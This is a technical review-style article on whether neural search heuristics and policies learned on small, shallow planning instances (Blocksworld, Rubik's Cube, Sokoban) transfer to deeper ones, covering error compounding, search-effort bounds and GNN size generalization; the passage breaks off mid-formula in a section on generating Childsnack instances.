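# Do search heuristics learned on shallow problems transfer to deeper instances?

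## Learned guidance for search, and what makes an instance deeper

Heuristic search is a family of methods in artificial intelligence for problems whose solution is a sequence of steps, such as solving a puzzle, planning deliveries or proving a theorem. A program starts from the current situation, generates the situations each possible step leads to, and continues until it finds one that meets the goal. The number of possible sequences grows too quickly with their length for a program to try them all, so it needs a heuristic, an estimate of which situations are closest to the goal. People have long written heuristics by hand or derived them from a problem's formal description. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have also trained neural networks to supply them.

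Researchers usually train a network to guide search on small problems and hope that it stays useful on large ones. In *Graph Learning for Planning*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2024) describe the aim of their field as learning from small tasks in order to plan for tasks of any size. They note that training tasks have bounded size and test tasks do not, so the two come from different distributions, while the usual mathematical tools for bounding a network's error on new data assume similar distributions. How well learned guidance transfers to larger problems therefore has to be tested mostly by experiment.

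### A search tree with three blocks

Blocksworld is one of the oldest test problems in planning. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (Asai, 2018) describes the common version, in which named blocks stand in stacks on a table and an arm moves them one at a time. The arm can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, and can put it down on the table or on another block.

In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) use an instance with three blocks, A, B and C, as an illustration. C stands on B, B stands on A, and the goal is to have A on B. A state is a full description of what stands on what and what the arm holds, and its branching factor is the number of actions available there. The initial state has a branching factor of one, because the only possible action is lifting C. The next state has two, because C can go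 on the table or back on B. When C is on the table and the arm holds B, there are three. The solution lies at depth six because the shortest plan has six steps: lift C, put it on the table, lift B, put it on the table, lift A, put it on B.

The search tree has a node for each state the program reaches and an edge for each action. Expanding a node means applying every available action and adding the resulting states as its children. If every node had three children, there would be 729 nodes at depth 6 and about 3.5 billion at depth 20. Many of these would be repeats, since different paths lead to the same arrangement, and most programs record the states they have already reached. But the number of distinct states also grows with the number of blocks. *Elaboration Tolerant Representation of Markov Decision Process* (2019) gives 13 arrangements for three blocks, and *Understanding and Enhancing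 the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) gives 73 for four.

### Values, Q-values and policies

A value function assigns a number to each state, in planning usually the estimated number of steps left. Sometimes the exact function fits on one line. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, consider the task of clearing one particular block and give

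V = 2n + H,

where n is the number of blocks above the target and H is 1 if the arm holds a block and 0 otherwise. Each block in the way costs one lift and one put-down. In the tower above, with A as the target, V is 4, which is exactly right if the arm must also end up empty. The total number of blocks does not appear in the formula, so it holds for three hundred blocks as well as for three. A network that had learned this function from short towers would have nothing more to learn from tall ones. But training could also produce some other function that agrees with it on short towers and nowhere else, and the training data alone would not show the difference.

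A Q-value scores an action in a state. It is the cost of the action plus the value of the state that follows. What it saves is computation. With a value function the program has to generate every child and run the network on each one, whereas a suitable network can output the Q-values of all actions in a single run. Agostinelli, Shmakov and colleagues (2021), in *A\* Search Without Expansions*, built a search on this idea. When they gave it a Rubik's Cube with 157 times as many actions, it took 3.7 times as long, against 37 times for the ordinary method. (Some authors count rewards instead of costs. For Aichmüller and colleagues each step earns −1 and the best action has the highest Q-value.)

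A policy gives each action a probability or preference directly, without estimating distance. Any value function also yields a policy, which is to move to the child with the lowest value.

### From scores to moves

Greedy execution is the least compute-intensive way to use any of these. The program takes the top-ranked action in each state and never backtracks. Its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the solution, as Chen and colleagues note, but it is not guaranteed to reach the goal. Suppose that in the three-block example the program has just lifted B and the network ranks "put B back on A" first. The program returns to the previous state, gets the same scores, lifts B again, and loops forever. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, prevent such loops by forbidding a policy to visit any state twice.

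Best-first search keeps a frontier, the set of all nodes generated but not yet expanded, and always expands the one with the lowest score

f = g + w·h.

Here g is the cost of the path from the start to the node, h is the estimated cost from the node to the goal, and w is a weight. Setting w = 1 gives A*, which finds a shortest solution if h never overestimates. Setting w above 1 gives weighted A* (WA*), which gives the estimate more influence and usually finishes sooner, with a somewhat longer solution. Greedy best-first search drops g and uses f = h.

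If one frontier node has g = 2 and h = 4 and another has g = 5 and h = 2, A* scores them 6 and 7 and expands the shallower one. WA* with w = 2 scores them 10 and 9 and expands the deeper one, as does greedy best-first search. Some papers weight g instead. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026), for example, multiplies g by a factor λ below 1. When λ is above zero, this orders the frontier exactly as WA* with w = 1/λ does.

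Unlike greedy execution, greedy best-first search can abandon a path and resume another, and given enough time and memory it finds a solution if one exists. It also compares nodes from across the tree, rather than only the actions available in one state, so the network has to score unrelated states on the same scale.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is best known from board games, especially from AlphaZero, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes how the search runs a network on each new position it reaches to get a policy and a value. Each simulation starts at the current position and descends the tree. At every node it picks the move with the highest sum of average result so far and an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a higher probability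 under the policy and smaller for moves already tried often. When the simulation reaches a new position, the program uses the network's value to update the averages along the path. After a set number of simulations, it typically plays the move it has visited most.

Here, unlike in planning, the value is the expected outcome of the game, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) scores as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A certain win has a value of +1 whether it takes five moves or fifty.

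### Why the training problems are small

Training a network requires labels, the correct answers its outputs should match, and one source of labels is a solver. Ståhlberg and colleagues took a random walk through each training instance, ran A* from every state on the walk, and recorded each state on the shortest plans A* found, together with its distance to the goal. The computation A* requires limits how large the instances can be. Gros and colleagues gave their optimal planner 20 minutes and 64 GB of memory per instance, and could get no labels from instances it failed to solve within those limits.

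In Blocksworld, finding a plan is easy even for large instances, but computing the exact distance to the goal is hard. Asai explains that a program can always put every block on the table and then build the stacks it wants, in a number of steps proportional to the number of blocks. Deciding whether a plan exists within a given number of steps, however, is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Chen and colleagues doubt that exact distances are the right training target, and get better results by training a network only to rank states in the right order. Researchers still mostly use distances because an optimal planner produces them automatically.

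The other source is the system's own successful searches. Aichmüller and colleagues start with an uninformed network, use it to guide WA* on the training instances, and train it on what the search finds to improve the next search. This needs no outside solver, but a search has to succeed before the network can learn. On the 24-puzzle, a 5×5 board of sliding tiles, the search never reached the goal during training, and the system then solved none of 1,000 test instances. Earlier systems had solved the same puzzle, partly by raising the search budget after each failure.

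Working backwards avoids some of this. The software that Agostinelli describes can start at the goal and take k random steps away from it, with k drawn uniformly between 0 and a limit K. An optional setting starts K at 1 and doubles it whenever the system solves half of its instances. The method suits the Rubik's Cube, where every turn has an inverse, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where the program can pull boxes instead of pushing them. But a random walk often doubles back, so a state reached in k steps may be much closer to the goal than k, and a long walk does not guarantee a deep instance.

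### How one network runs on instances of any size

An ordinary network takes an input of fixed length, so one built for three blocks cannot accept a fourth, but a graph neural network (GNN) can. In the version of Ståhlberg and colleagues, every object has a vector of 32 numbers. For each fact that holds in the state, such as "C is on B", a small network specific to the relation "on" takes the vectors of the objects involved and produces one message for each of them. The GNN combines each object's incoming messages, by adding them or by taking a smoothed maximum, and another small network computes the object's new vector. After a fixed number of rounds, the GNN pools the vectors of all objects into a single number, the value. A state with three hundred blocks has more facts and more messages, but the GNN processes it with the same small networks and the same weights.

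That lets the network run on any instance, but its output may still be wrong. One reason is that information travels along only one fact per round, so in the three-block tower the vector of A depends on C only after two rounds. With 30 rounds, the network of Ståhlberg and colleagues can find shortest paths of at most 60 steps.

Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, work out what is lost when the reach is too short. Put an independent random number on each node of a ring, and let the target at a node be the sum of all numbers within r steps on either side, scaled to variance 1. A network with k rounds, k smaller than r, has access to 2k + 1 of the 2r + 1 numbers, and its mean squared error cannot fall below

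1 − (2k + 1)/(2r + 1).

With k = 3 and r = 10, that is two thirds of the variance, and more training does not reduce it. If r grows with the ring, a network with a fixed number of rounds does worse as the ring gets larger. Running more rounds at test time lets the network reach the missing information, but each round adds a small error, and these errors can accumulate.

Even a network with enough reach can fail on larger graphs. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, consider the task of counting a graph's edges. A network can do this in one round, for graphs of any size, by computing each node's degree (its number of neighbours), adding up the degrees and halving the total. But if no node in the training graphs has more than ten neighbours, a network that outputs correct degrees up to ten and wrong values above ten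 also fits the training data perfectly, and the training loss does not favour the correct network. Their experiments suggest that this problem occurs in practice. When large graphs contained local patterns that small ones lacked, training tended to produce solutions that failed on the large graphs.

Networks trained on small graphs can work on much larger ones. *GraphUniverse* (2025) tested networks trained on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes on graphs of up to 700. Performance fell by only about 2% at finding communities, where a node's neighbourhood settles most of the answer. At counting all the triangles in a graph, a standard GNN that had done well on small graphs failed on large ones, while two designs with more global components held up. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) found that test error did not increase with graph size, on graphs of up to 1,024 nodes, when the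 training set and the training penalty suited the task. Size alone seems to matter less than whether the larger instance contains local patterns that training never covered, or requires combining information over longer distances than training did.

### Four meanings of "deeper"

Papers on this subject call test instances "larger", "harder" or "deeper" almost interchangeably, and at least four different changes hide behind the words.

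An instance can need a longer solution without being larger. In the same three-block tower, the goal "B is clear" takes one action and the goal "A is on B" takes six. Similarly, a Rubik's Cube takes more moves to solve when it is more thoroughly scrambled.

An instance can be deeper because it has more objects. In the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, a standard set of benchmarks, the largest Blocksworld training instance has 29 blocks and the largest test instance has 488. The longest example solution supplied with the benchmark has 102 steps in training and 1,786 in testing. But an instance can have more objects without being deeper. Ståhlberg and colleagues used a version of Miconic, a domain about a lift and its passengers, training on instances with 5 to 26 objects and testing on instances with 38 to 92. The shortest plans for the 95 test instances total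 378 steps, an average of about four each.

A harder instance can have more actions per state. The hardest test instance of Childsnack, a competition domain about making and serving sandwiches, has 46,703,541 applicable actions in its initial state. Solutions can also get shorter as the number of actions per state grows. Agostinelli and colleagues started with the 12 turns of the Rubik's Cube, then added combinations of two and then three turns as single actions. With 12, 156 and 1,884 actions, the lowest average solution lengths were about 21.5, 11.2 and 7.9 moves.

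Finally, the kind of structure can differ. PushWorld is a puzzle in which the player pushes shaped objects into place. A program generates its Level 0 instances, while people designed the Level 1 instances by hand, with larger and more varied shapes. Aichmüller and colleagues trained on Level 0 and tested on Level 1, but had to leave out five instances because they involved a relation that never occurs in Level 0. A GNN with a separate small network for each relation has no trained weights for a relation that was absent from training.

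Most benchmarks change several of these at once. Adding blocks in Blocksworld tends to lengthen the plan and also gives the arm more blocks to choose from. A failure at 488 blocks does not by itself show which change caused it.

### Measures of success, and how they mislead

Coverage, the share of test instances that a system solves within its limits, means little unless those limits are stated. Chen and colleagues allow 30 minutes and 8 GB per instance, while on the same competition benchmark Aichmüller and colleagues allow 10,000 expansions or one hour, whichever comes first. Coverage also depends on the choice of instances. Gros and colleagues found that the competition's Blocksworld test set has such large gaps between sizes that average coverage at a given size is mostly 0% or 100%. When they generated enough instances at every size, they saw a clear decline that the competition data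 had not shown. Coverage also doesn't count mistakes that still leave the instance solved within the limits. Ståhlberg and colleagues used a stricter test that counted every step off a shortest path as an error.

The number of node expansions measures search effort independently of the computer, but it leaves out how long each expansion takes. On one set of Sokoban puzzles, WA* with Aichmüller and colleagues' network needed 207 expansions on average, about a sixteenth of the 3,298 needed by an earlier WA* system, yet both took about 22 seconds. The timings come from different set-ups, so they are only roughly comparable.

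Solution length and effort are usually averaged over solved instances only, which can make the weaker method look better. In Spanner, another competition domain, the greedy policy of Aichmüller and colleagues solved every instance, with an average of 216 steps. WA* with the same network solved 27%, with an average of 14 steps. Those were most likely the instances with short solutions, since WA* failed on nearly three quarters of the set. A fair comparison uses only instances that both methods solved, or counts each failure at the full budget.

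In board games the usual measure is win rate, the share of games won against a given opponent, which always depends on how well that opponent plays. A network that plays badly on a large board will still win about half its games against an equally bad one. A steady win rate from small boards to large ones can therefore mean either that the skill transferred or that both players got worse by a similar amount.

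## How errors in guidance turn into search effort as depth grows

In a mathematical model, we can lengthen the solution while holding the branching factor and the accuracy of the guidance fixed, then calculate how many expansions the search needs. It is hard to isolate depth this way in a benchmark. In most such models, the number of expansions grows exponentially with depth unless the guidance gets more accurate as solutions get longer. How fast it grows depends on the kind of error and on the search algorithm that uses the guidance.

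### Policy errors multiply along the path

Suppose a problem has one solution, at depth d, and a policy gives the right action probability p at every step. The whole path then has probability p^d. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, turned this into a limit on search effort. Their Levin tree search is a best-first search that always expands the node with the lowest ratio d/π, where d is the node's depth and π is the product of the action probabilities leading to it. They proved that it finds the solution after at most d/π expansions, which in this case is

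d / p^d.

To prove the bound, let c be the solution's ratio of depth to probability. Every node expanded before the solution has a ratio of at most c, so a branch that ends at depth k with probability q satisfies k ≤ c·q and contributes at most c·q nodes. Each node divides its probability among its children, so the probabilities of all the branch ends add up to at most 1, and all branches together contain at most c nodes. The ratio has to include depth because a search that ranked nodes by probability alone could follow an endless chain of forced moves with probability 1/2 and never try a solution with probability 1/4.

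| Depth | Probability of the path at p = 0.99 | Limit on expansions at p = 0.99 | Limit on expansions at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 273 | 111 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 23 million | 2,720 |

If ε = 1 − p is the error per step, p^d is close to e^(−εd), and the limit is about d·e^(εd). To keep the exponential factor from growing, ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/d, so a policy that is good enough at depth 100 needs a tenth of the error per step at depth 1,000. Shallow training problems do little to push the error that low. At depth 10 the two policies in the table differ by only one expansion, so results at that depth would barely distinguish them, but at depth 1,000 their limits differ by a factor of more than 8,000.

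These figures are upper limits, and a more careful count lowers them somewhat. In *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) note that d/π counts shared ancestors more than once. They replace it with the sum of 1/π over all nodes on the path, which is about 2.3 million at p = 0.99 and depth 1,000. This bound is fairly tight, because the number of nodes that score at least as well as the solution is at least roughly the sum divided by the average branching factor. A better algorithm does not help in general either, since *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) cites a proof that, for any policy, there are sets of problems on which every algorithm needs on the order of d/π expansions in the worst case.

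Greedy execution needs the right action to rank first at every step. If a policy gives the right action probability 0.51 each time, greedy execution solves a problem of depth 100 in 100 steps, while the limit on node expansions for Levin tree search is about 10^31. But if the right action ranks second even once, greedy execution leaves the path, perhaps for good. In Levin tree search, one step where the right action has probability 0.1 makes the limit only about ten times larger. Mild uncertainty at every step therefore increases the search effort far more than an occasional bad mistake does.

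Long problems can be easier than the table suggests if they have many solutions or intermediate goals. The 2018 paper describes an algorithm that samples paths from the policy, and its expected effort depends on the combined probability of all solutions within a given depth. Intermediate goals help by dividing the search into shorter ones. Given ten waypoints, 100 steps apart, on the way to a solution at depth 1,000, a program could run ten separate searches at p = 0.99, for at most 2,730 expansions in total instead of 23 million. Such waypoints are rarely available in practice, so the 2024 algorithm spreads its effort over searches that start from many nodes, giving more to nodes that look like progress. In the best case, q such starting points reduce an effort of T to about q times the q-th root of T. The paper leaves open how to learn which nodes to favor. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts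 for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the basic bound outside planning, to search over a language model's intermediate reasoning steps.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

Assuming a constant p is optimistic, because a policy learns its probabilities on particular states. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, its expected number of errors over T steps can grow as T²ε when it acts by itself, whereas independent errors would add up to Tε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that one error can lead to states missing from the recordings, where the policy may do much worse.

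In the worst case, the copy chooses wrongly at every step after its first error. With ε = 0.01, it would make about 0.5 errors on average in 10 steps and 37 in 100. If it stayed in familiar states after each error, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, runs the learner, has the expert label every state it reaches with the right action, adds these labels to the training data and retrains. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows as u·T·ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In Blocksworld u is small, because the arm can pick up a misplaced block again. In Sokoban a box pushed into a corner stays there, so one push can make an instance unsolvable. DAgger has no advantage over plain copying when mistakes can't be undone, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation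 Learning* (2020) proves that DAgger cannot improve on plain copying in the worst case.

The quadratic growth is less inevitable than it seemed for most of the following decade. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed copying with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a low probability on the expert's action, and bounded the error of a whole run at once instead of step by step. If the total reward has a fixed range and the same policy acts at every step, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the number of steps in a run (the horizon). Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game fit the theory. But the analysis assumes that the demonstrations are as long as the runs used to test the copy, and that the learner can represent the expert exactly. Longer tasks therefore need not require more full-length demonstrations,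 but the result does not cover a policy that learned from 10-step demonstrations and has to act for 1,000 steps.

Compounding can be worse for continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon even if the controlled system is stable. Planning and puzzles have discrete actions, for which compounding appears less severe, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

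### Errors in the estimated distance

The classic model for value functions is a tree in which every node has b children and one node, at depth d, is the goal. Pearl's *Heuristic Search Theory* surveys the early results for A* on such trees. With perfect estimates, A* goes straight to the goal. If the estimates are too low by at most a fixed number of steps, the effort grows linearly with depth, but if they are too low by a fixed percentage, it can grow exponentially. To keep growth polynomial, typical errors must increase no faster than the logarithm of the distance to the goal. This condition is hard to meet because, as Pearl notes, estimates often get worse farther from the goal.

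Dinh, Dinh and colleagues (2012), in *The Time Complexity of A\*, with Approximate Heuristics on Multiple-Solution Search Spaces*, allow for more than one solution. If the estimates are too low by a fraction of at most e, A* expands no more than

2b^(e·d) + d·N

nodes, where N is the number of solutions shorter than (1 + e)d. The exponential term is easy to see in an example. Let b be 3, let every estimate be 10% too low, and let the best solution have 100 steps while every branch off that path leads only to solutions of 110 steps. A node at depth 9 on such a branch is 101 steps from its nearest solution, so its score is f = 9 + 90.9 = 99.9. That is below 100, and A* has to expand the node before it can accept the 100-step solution. The same is true of every shallower node, and at depth 10, where b^(e·d) is 59,049, the scores tie with the best solution. For a 10-step solution the same 10%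 error gives b^(e·d) = 3, and for a 1,000-step solution it gives about 5 × 10^47.

A* expands fewer nodes in a tree with only one solution, because every wrong step has to be undone, which adds to the true distance and leads A* to abandon wrong branches sooner. Dinh and colleagues quote a lower bound by Gaschnig for this case, in which the exponent is e·d/(2 − e). In the example, the bound is about 320 nodes at depth 100, far fewer than 59,049, but still about 10^25 at depth 1,000. But when there are very many near-optimal solutions, A* expands almost as many nodes as a search without a heuristic, however accurate the estimates are.

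Experiments broadly support the exponential relation. Dinh and colleagues ran A* on knapsack problems, which ask for the most valuable selection of items under a weight limit, and varied the heuristic's accuracy. On most instances the logarithm of the number of expansions rose almost linearly with the error. They tested large errors, with e between 0.5 and 1, so the results are weaker evidence for heuristics that are nearly right.

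Outside the model, search effort rarely grows only linearly with depth, even when the heuristic's error is constant. Helmert and Röger (2007), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, subtracted a small constant from the exact distance to the goal, stopping at zero. In Gripper, one of their test domains, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With estimates one step too low, A* had to expand at least 125 states when the shortest plan had 11 steps, 5,885 when it had 23, and 5,046,269 when it had 47. In Blocksworld, where the task was to move the top block of a tower to the bottom, the same one-step error led to at least 254 expansions with 8 blocks and 2,605,384 with 14.

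The older result assumed a single goal and a single path to each state. In Gripper, the robot can carry the balls in many different orders, so a huge number of states lie on some shortest plan. If the estimates are one step too low, all these states score below the true length of the plan, and A* must expand them all to rule out a shorter one.

Most of this effort goes into proving that the plan is the shortest. Helmert and Röger mention that FF, a planner that accepts longer plans, solved the whole standard set of Gripper problems in a few milliseconds. Greedy best-first search with their heuristic would also have little trouble, because it uses only the order of the states, and subtracting a constant leaves that order unchanged until the search is almost at the goal.

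### Why order matters more than distance

A heuristic with large errors can still guide search perfectly. If a network's estimates are all ten times the true distances, greedy best-first search makes the same choices as it would with the true distances. Small errors, however, can mislead it. If two children of a state are 5 and 6 steps from the goal and the network estimates 5.6 and 5.4, each estimate is off by only 0.6, but the search expands the farther child first.

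As depth grows, the same percentage error can more easily put states in the wrong order. In a puzzle where every move has an inverse, the children of a state differ by at most two steps in their distance to the goal. An error of 5% is half a step when the goal is 10 steps away and five steps when it is 100 steps away. A five-step error can easily reverse the order of the children, unless their errors are nearly equal. The errors may well be nearly equal, since the children of one state tend to look alike, but then the average error is a poor guide to how well the network ranks them.

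*Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (2023) argues for training heuristics to rank states, because even the true distance to the goal does not guarantee that a search finds an optimal solution with the fewest possible expansions. For that, the states along an optimal solution have to rank ahead of their competitors on the frontier, and many different functions can achieve this. The paper also argues that ranking is easier to learn, and in its experiments on eight problems ranking always did better than estimating distances. Earlier, Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2016) found in *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* that heuristics trained to rank solved more competition problems than heuristics fitted to distances by ordinary regression.

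Part of the advantage of a ranking loss comes from the training data. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) considers a network that fits the distances along an example plan perfectly, say 3, 2, 1 and 0. Those four labels don't constrain the values the network gives to states next to the plan. If it gives a wrong first move the value 1, greedy best-first search tries that move before the right one, which has value 2, even though the training error is zero. A ranking loss compares each state on the plan with its alternatives, so with zero error greedy best-first search follows the plan directly. This guarantee covers only the training plan, and the network can still order states wrongly in a larger instance.

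A* needs somewhat more than the correct order of states, because it adds the cost so far to each estimate. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, prove that two heuristics make A* perform identically if they agree on the difference between every pair of states. So an estimate that was one step too low for every state, including the goal, would do no harm. In Helmert and Röger's version, the goal keeps its correct value of zero while the estimates for all other states drop by one, which is enough to make the search effort explode.

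### Search seeks out optimistic errors

A state can have the lowest score on the frontier because it is close to the goal or because the network has underestimated its distance. The second explanation becomes more likely as the frontier grows. If every state on the frontier is really 20 steps from the goal, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest estimate averages about 17 in a frontier of 10 states, 13.5 among 1,000, and 12.3 among 10,000. Deeper searches have larger frontiers, so they run into larger errors even if the network is no less accurate on average, and testing the network on randomly chosen states would not reveal this.

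Distribution shift adds to the problem. When the training states come mostly from good solutions, the training data includes few of the unusual states that a search reaches by mistake. If the network underestimates the distance from these states to the goal, the search moves them to the front of its queue, whereas the search passes over states whose distance the network overestimates.

One such error can make the search expand thousands of extra states. Suppose greedy best-first search has a useful state on the frontier with an estimate of 20 and a useless one with an estimate of 10, and the estimates below the useless state rise by one with each step. With three children per state, the search expands ten levels, or 29,524 states, before it returns to the useful one. If the network makes the same error on the states below, which resemble the first, the search expands even more states before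 returning.

A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so it cannot assign too much probability to every action at once. That is why a single mistake increases Levin tree search's effort by only a fixed factor. Methods that follow rewards, including AlphaZero's search, lack this protection. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis write that these methods spend most of their time below the first promising node they find, and that recovering from a misleading reward can take time doubly exponential in the depth of the solution. This worst case requires a tree in which the good outcome is well hidden.

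### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Game-playing programs usually choose moves by minimax search. The program looks some moves ahead, estimates the value of the positions it reaches, and works back to the current position, assuming each player picks the best move. Searching deeper normally improves play, but around 1980 Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl analysed artificial games in which searching deeper made decisions worse. Nau called this pathology, and it is now usually called lookahead pathology.

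Pearl's survey explains that minimax treats uncertain estimates as if they were exact. Suppose the opponent has two replies to each of the program's moves. After move A, the replies leave the program with a 0.3 or a 0.4 probability of being in a winning position. After move B, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9. Minimax takes the lower number for each move and so chooses A. But the position after a move is a winning one only if the program can win against both replies. If the probabilities are independent, the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for A and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for B, so B is better. Minimax repeats this mistake at each extra level. In defence of minimax, Pearl says that an opponent who relies on the same estimates will choose the reply that minimax predicts.

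Real games seldom show lookahead pathology. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, a 2010 study by Nau and others traced it to three factors. It was strongest when the branching factor was high, when local similarity was low (neighbouring positions often had different true values), and when granularity was low (the evaluation function had few distinct values). The study found it in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

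Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether MCTS has the same weakness. They generated games in which every position is a win for one side. In a position where the player to move can win, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. They ran UCT, the standard form of MCTS without a learned policy, on 500 games of depth 50 for each combination of settings, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations. At γ = 1, more simulations led to worse decisions in every setting they tried. At γ = 0.9 this happened mainly with high branching factors and a lot of exploration, and at γ = 0.5 it almost never happened.

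Their formulas show why. Consider a player who can win, and compare the positions below a winning move with those below a losing one. Immediately after the move, all the positions in the first group are wins and all those in the second are losses. With each further level, the gap between the shares of wins shrinks by a factor of

k = 1 − γ(1 − 1/b).

For γ = 1 and two moves per position, k is one half, and after ten levels the two groups differ by about 0.1 percentage points. A higher branching factor makes k smaller. At γ = 0, the gap does not shrink. UCT averages the values of the positions it has visited, so a larger and more evenly spread tree adds more positions whose values no longer help tell the moves apart.

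This happens even if the evaluation of every position is correct. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove it for a critical rate γ of 1, but their proof needs an extremely large exploration constant, about 8,500 for 1,000 simulations in a game whose outcomes are +1 and −1. In their experiments, the effect appeared with much smaller constants. It also appeared with a fine-grained evaluation function, so it does not require a coarse one. In 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled, γ was above 0.9. They did not show that MCTS plays real chess worse with more simulations, and they leave open whether the effect occurs in real domains. Chess mixes high-γ positions with more forgiving ones, while γ is constant in their artificial games.

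### What learning theory guarantees

Learning theory asks how many training instances a heuristic needs before its average performance on them is a reliable guide to its performance on new ones. Futuhi and Sturtevant derive such bounds for A*. Performance can be any quantity between 0 and a maximum H, such as the number of expansions under a fixed limit. For the training average to lie within ε of the expected value with probability 1 − δ, a sufficient number of instances is on the order of

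(H²/ε²) · (D·log(H/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where D measures how flexible the class of heuristics is.

If the heuristic may take any value at each of n states, and all actions cost the same, D is at most of order n·log n. This bound is useless for the Rubik's Cube, which has 4.3 × 10^19 states. An abstraction that keeps only the corner pieces has m states, about 88 million, and reduces the bound to order m·log n. For a neural network, the bounds depend mainly on its width and depth instead of the number of states. The expansion limit H also matters. If deeper instances need a limit ten times higher, the same absolute precision requires at least a hundred times as many training instances.

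These bounds don't guarantee transfer to deeper instances, because they too assume that training and test instances come from the same distribution. The paper's basic setting also fixes the state graph and the goal, so instances differ only in where they start. If a heuristic is trained on lightly scrambled cubes, the guarantee covers only lightly scrambled cubes. A Blocksworld instance with more blocks has a different state graph, so it falls outside the setting. The paper extends the bounds to heuristics that take the goal as an input, which lets the goal vary, but the training instances must still represent the test instances.

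One of their results does hold for each instance separately. If A* may revisit states when it finds a lower-cost path to them, its solution exceeds the optimal cost by no more than the largest overestimate along an optimal path. This applies at any depth, but it limits only the cost of the solution. With a heuristic that returns zero everywhere, which never overestimates, A* finds an optimal solution but has to search blindly.

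## Planning: policies trained on small instances and run on large ones

A planning domain defines the kinds of facts and actions that can occur, and an instance adds the objects, the initial state and the goal. Blocksworld, for example, is one domain with infinitely many instances. To test transfer, researchers generate small instances, solve them with an optimal planner, train a GNN on the plans, and run the resulting policy greedily on larger instances of the same domain. This is a hard test because the policy runs without a search that could correct a bad choice.

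### From Action Schema Networks to graph neural networks

*Action Schema Networks* (Toyer, Trevizan and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the first neural networks that could transfer between instances of different sizes. The network has a small module for every possible action and every possible fact in an instance, and connects each action to the facts it requires or changes. Modules for actions built from the same template, such as "put x on y", share weights, so an instance with more blocks needs more modules but no new weights.

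Information travels only a fixed distance through such a network, as it does in a GNN with a fixed number of rounds. To compensate, the network also receives inputs from LM-cut, a conventional planning algorithm that finds sets of actions such that every plan must include at least one action from each set. Toyer and colleagues trained a policy on 5 to 9 blocks in a version of Blocksworld where actions sometimes fail. With the LM-cut inputs, it solved all 60 extra instances, which had 10 to 35 blocks. Without them, it failed to solve some. So part of the transfer came from LM-cut, which analyses each new instance afresh.

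Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues (2019), in *ASNets*, trained on 50 ordinary Blocksworld instances with 8 to 10 blocks and then solved all 18,300 test instances, which had 18 to 50 blocks. Some policies trained on a smaller set had got stuck in loops because the top few blocks of every tower were on the right blocks and the misplaced ones were too far down for the network to detect. On sliding-tile puzzles, the method learned to solve the training instances but failed on larger boards.

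Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas (2020), in *Generalized Planning With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a GNN policy by trial and error. In four of their five domains, greedy execution solved all but the hardest instances. In the fifth, Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. There the policy did well on the training instances but failed on much larger ones. Rivlin et al. suggest that a different network might help by keeping the policy on one goal until that goal is achieved.

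Ståhlberg and colleagues presented a GNN at a planning conference in 2022 that takes only the facts of the state and the goal as input, with no inputs from a planner. It learns a value function, which the policy follows greedily. Gros and colleagues examined how far this network generalizes to larger instances.

### Finding the size at which a policy fails

The competition's test sets have gaps, so Gros and colleagues generate their own instances at every size, where size is the number of objects.

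A number of objects does not settle what an instance looks like. In Childsnack, the generator creates three objects for each child, one for each tray and each sandwich, and three tables, so

n = 3 · children + trays + sandwiches + 3,

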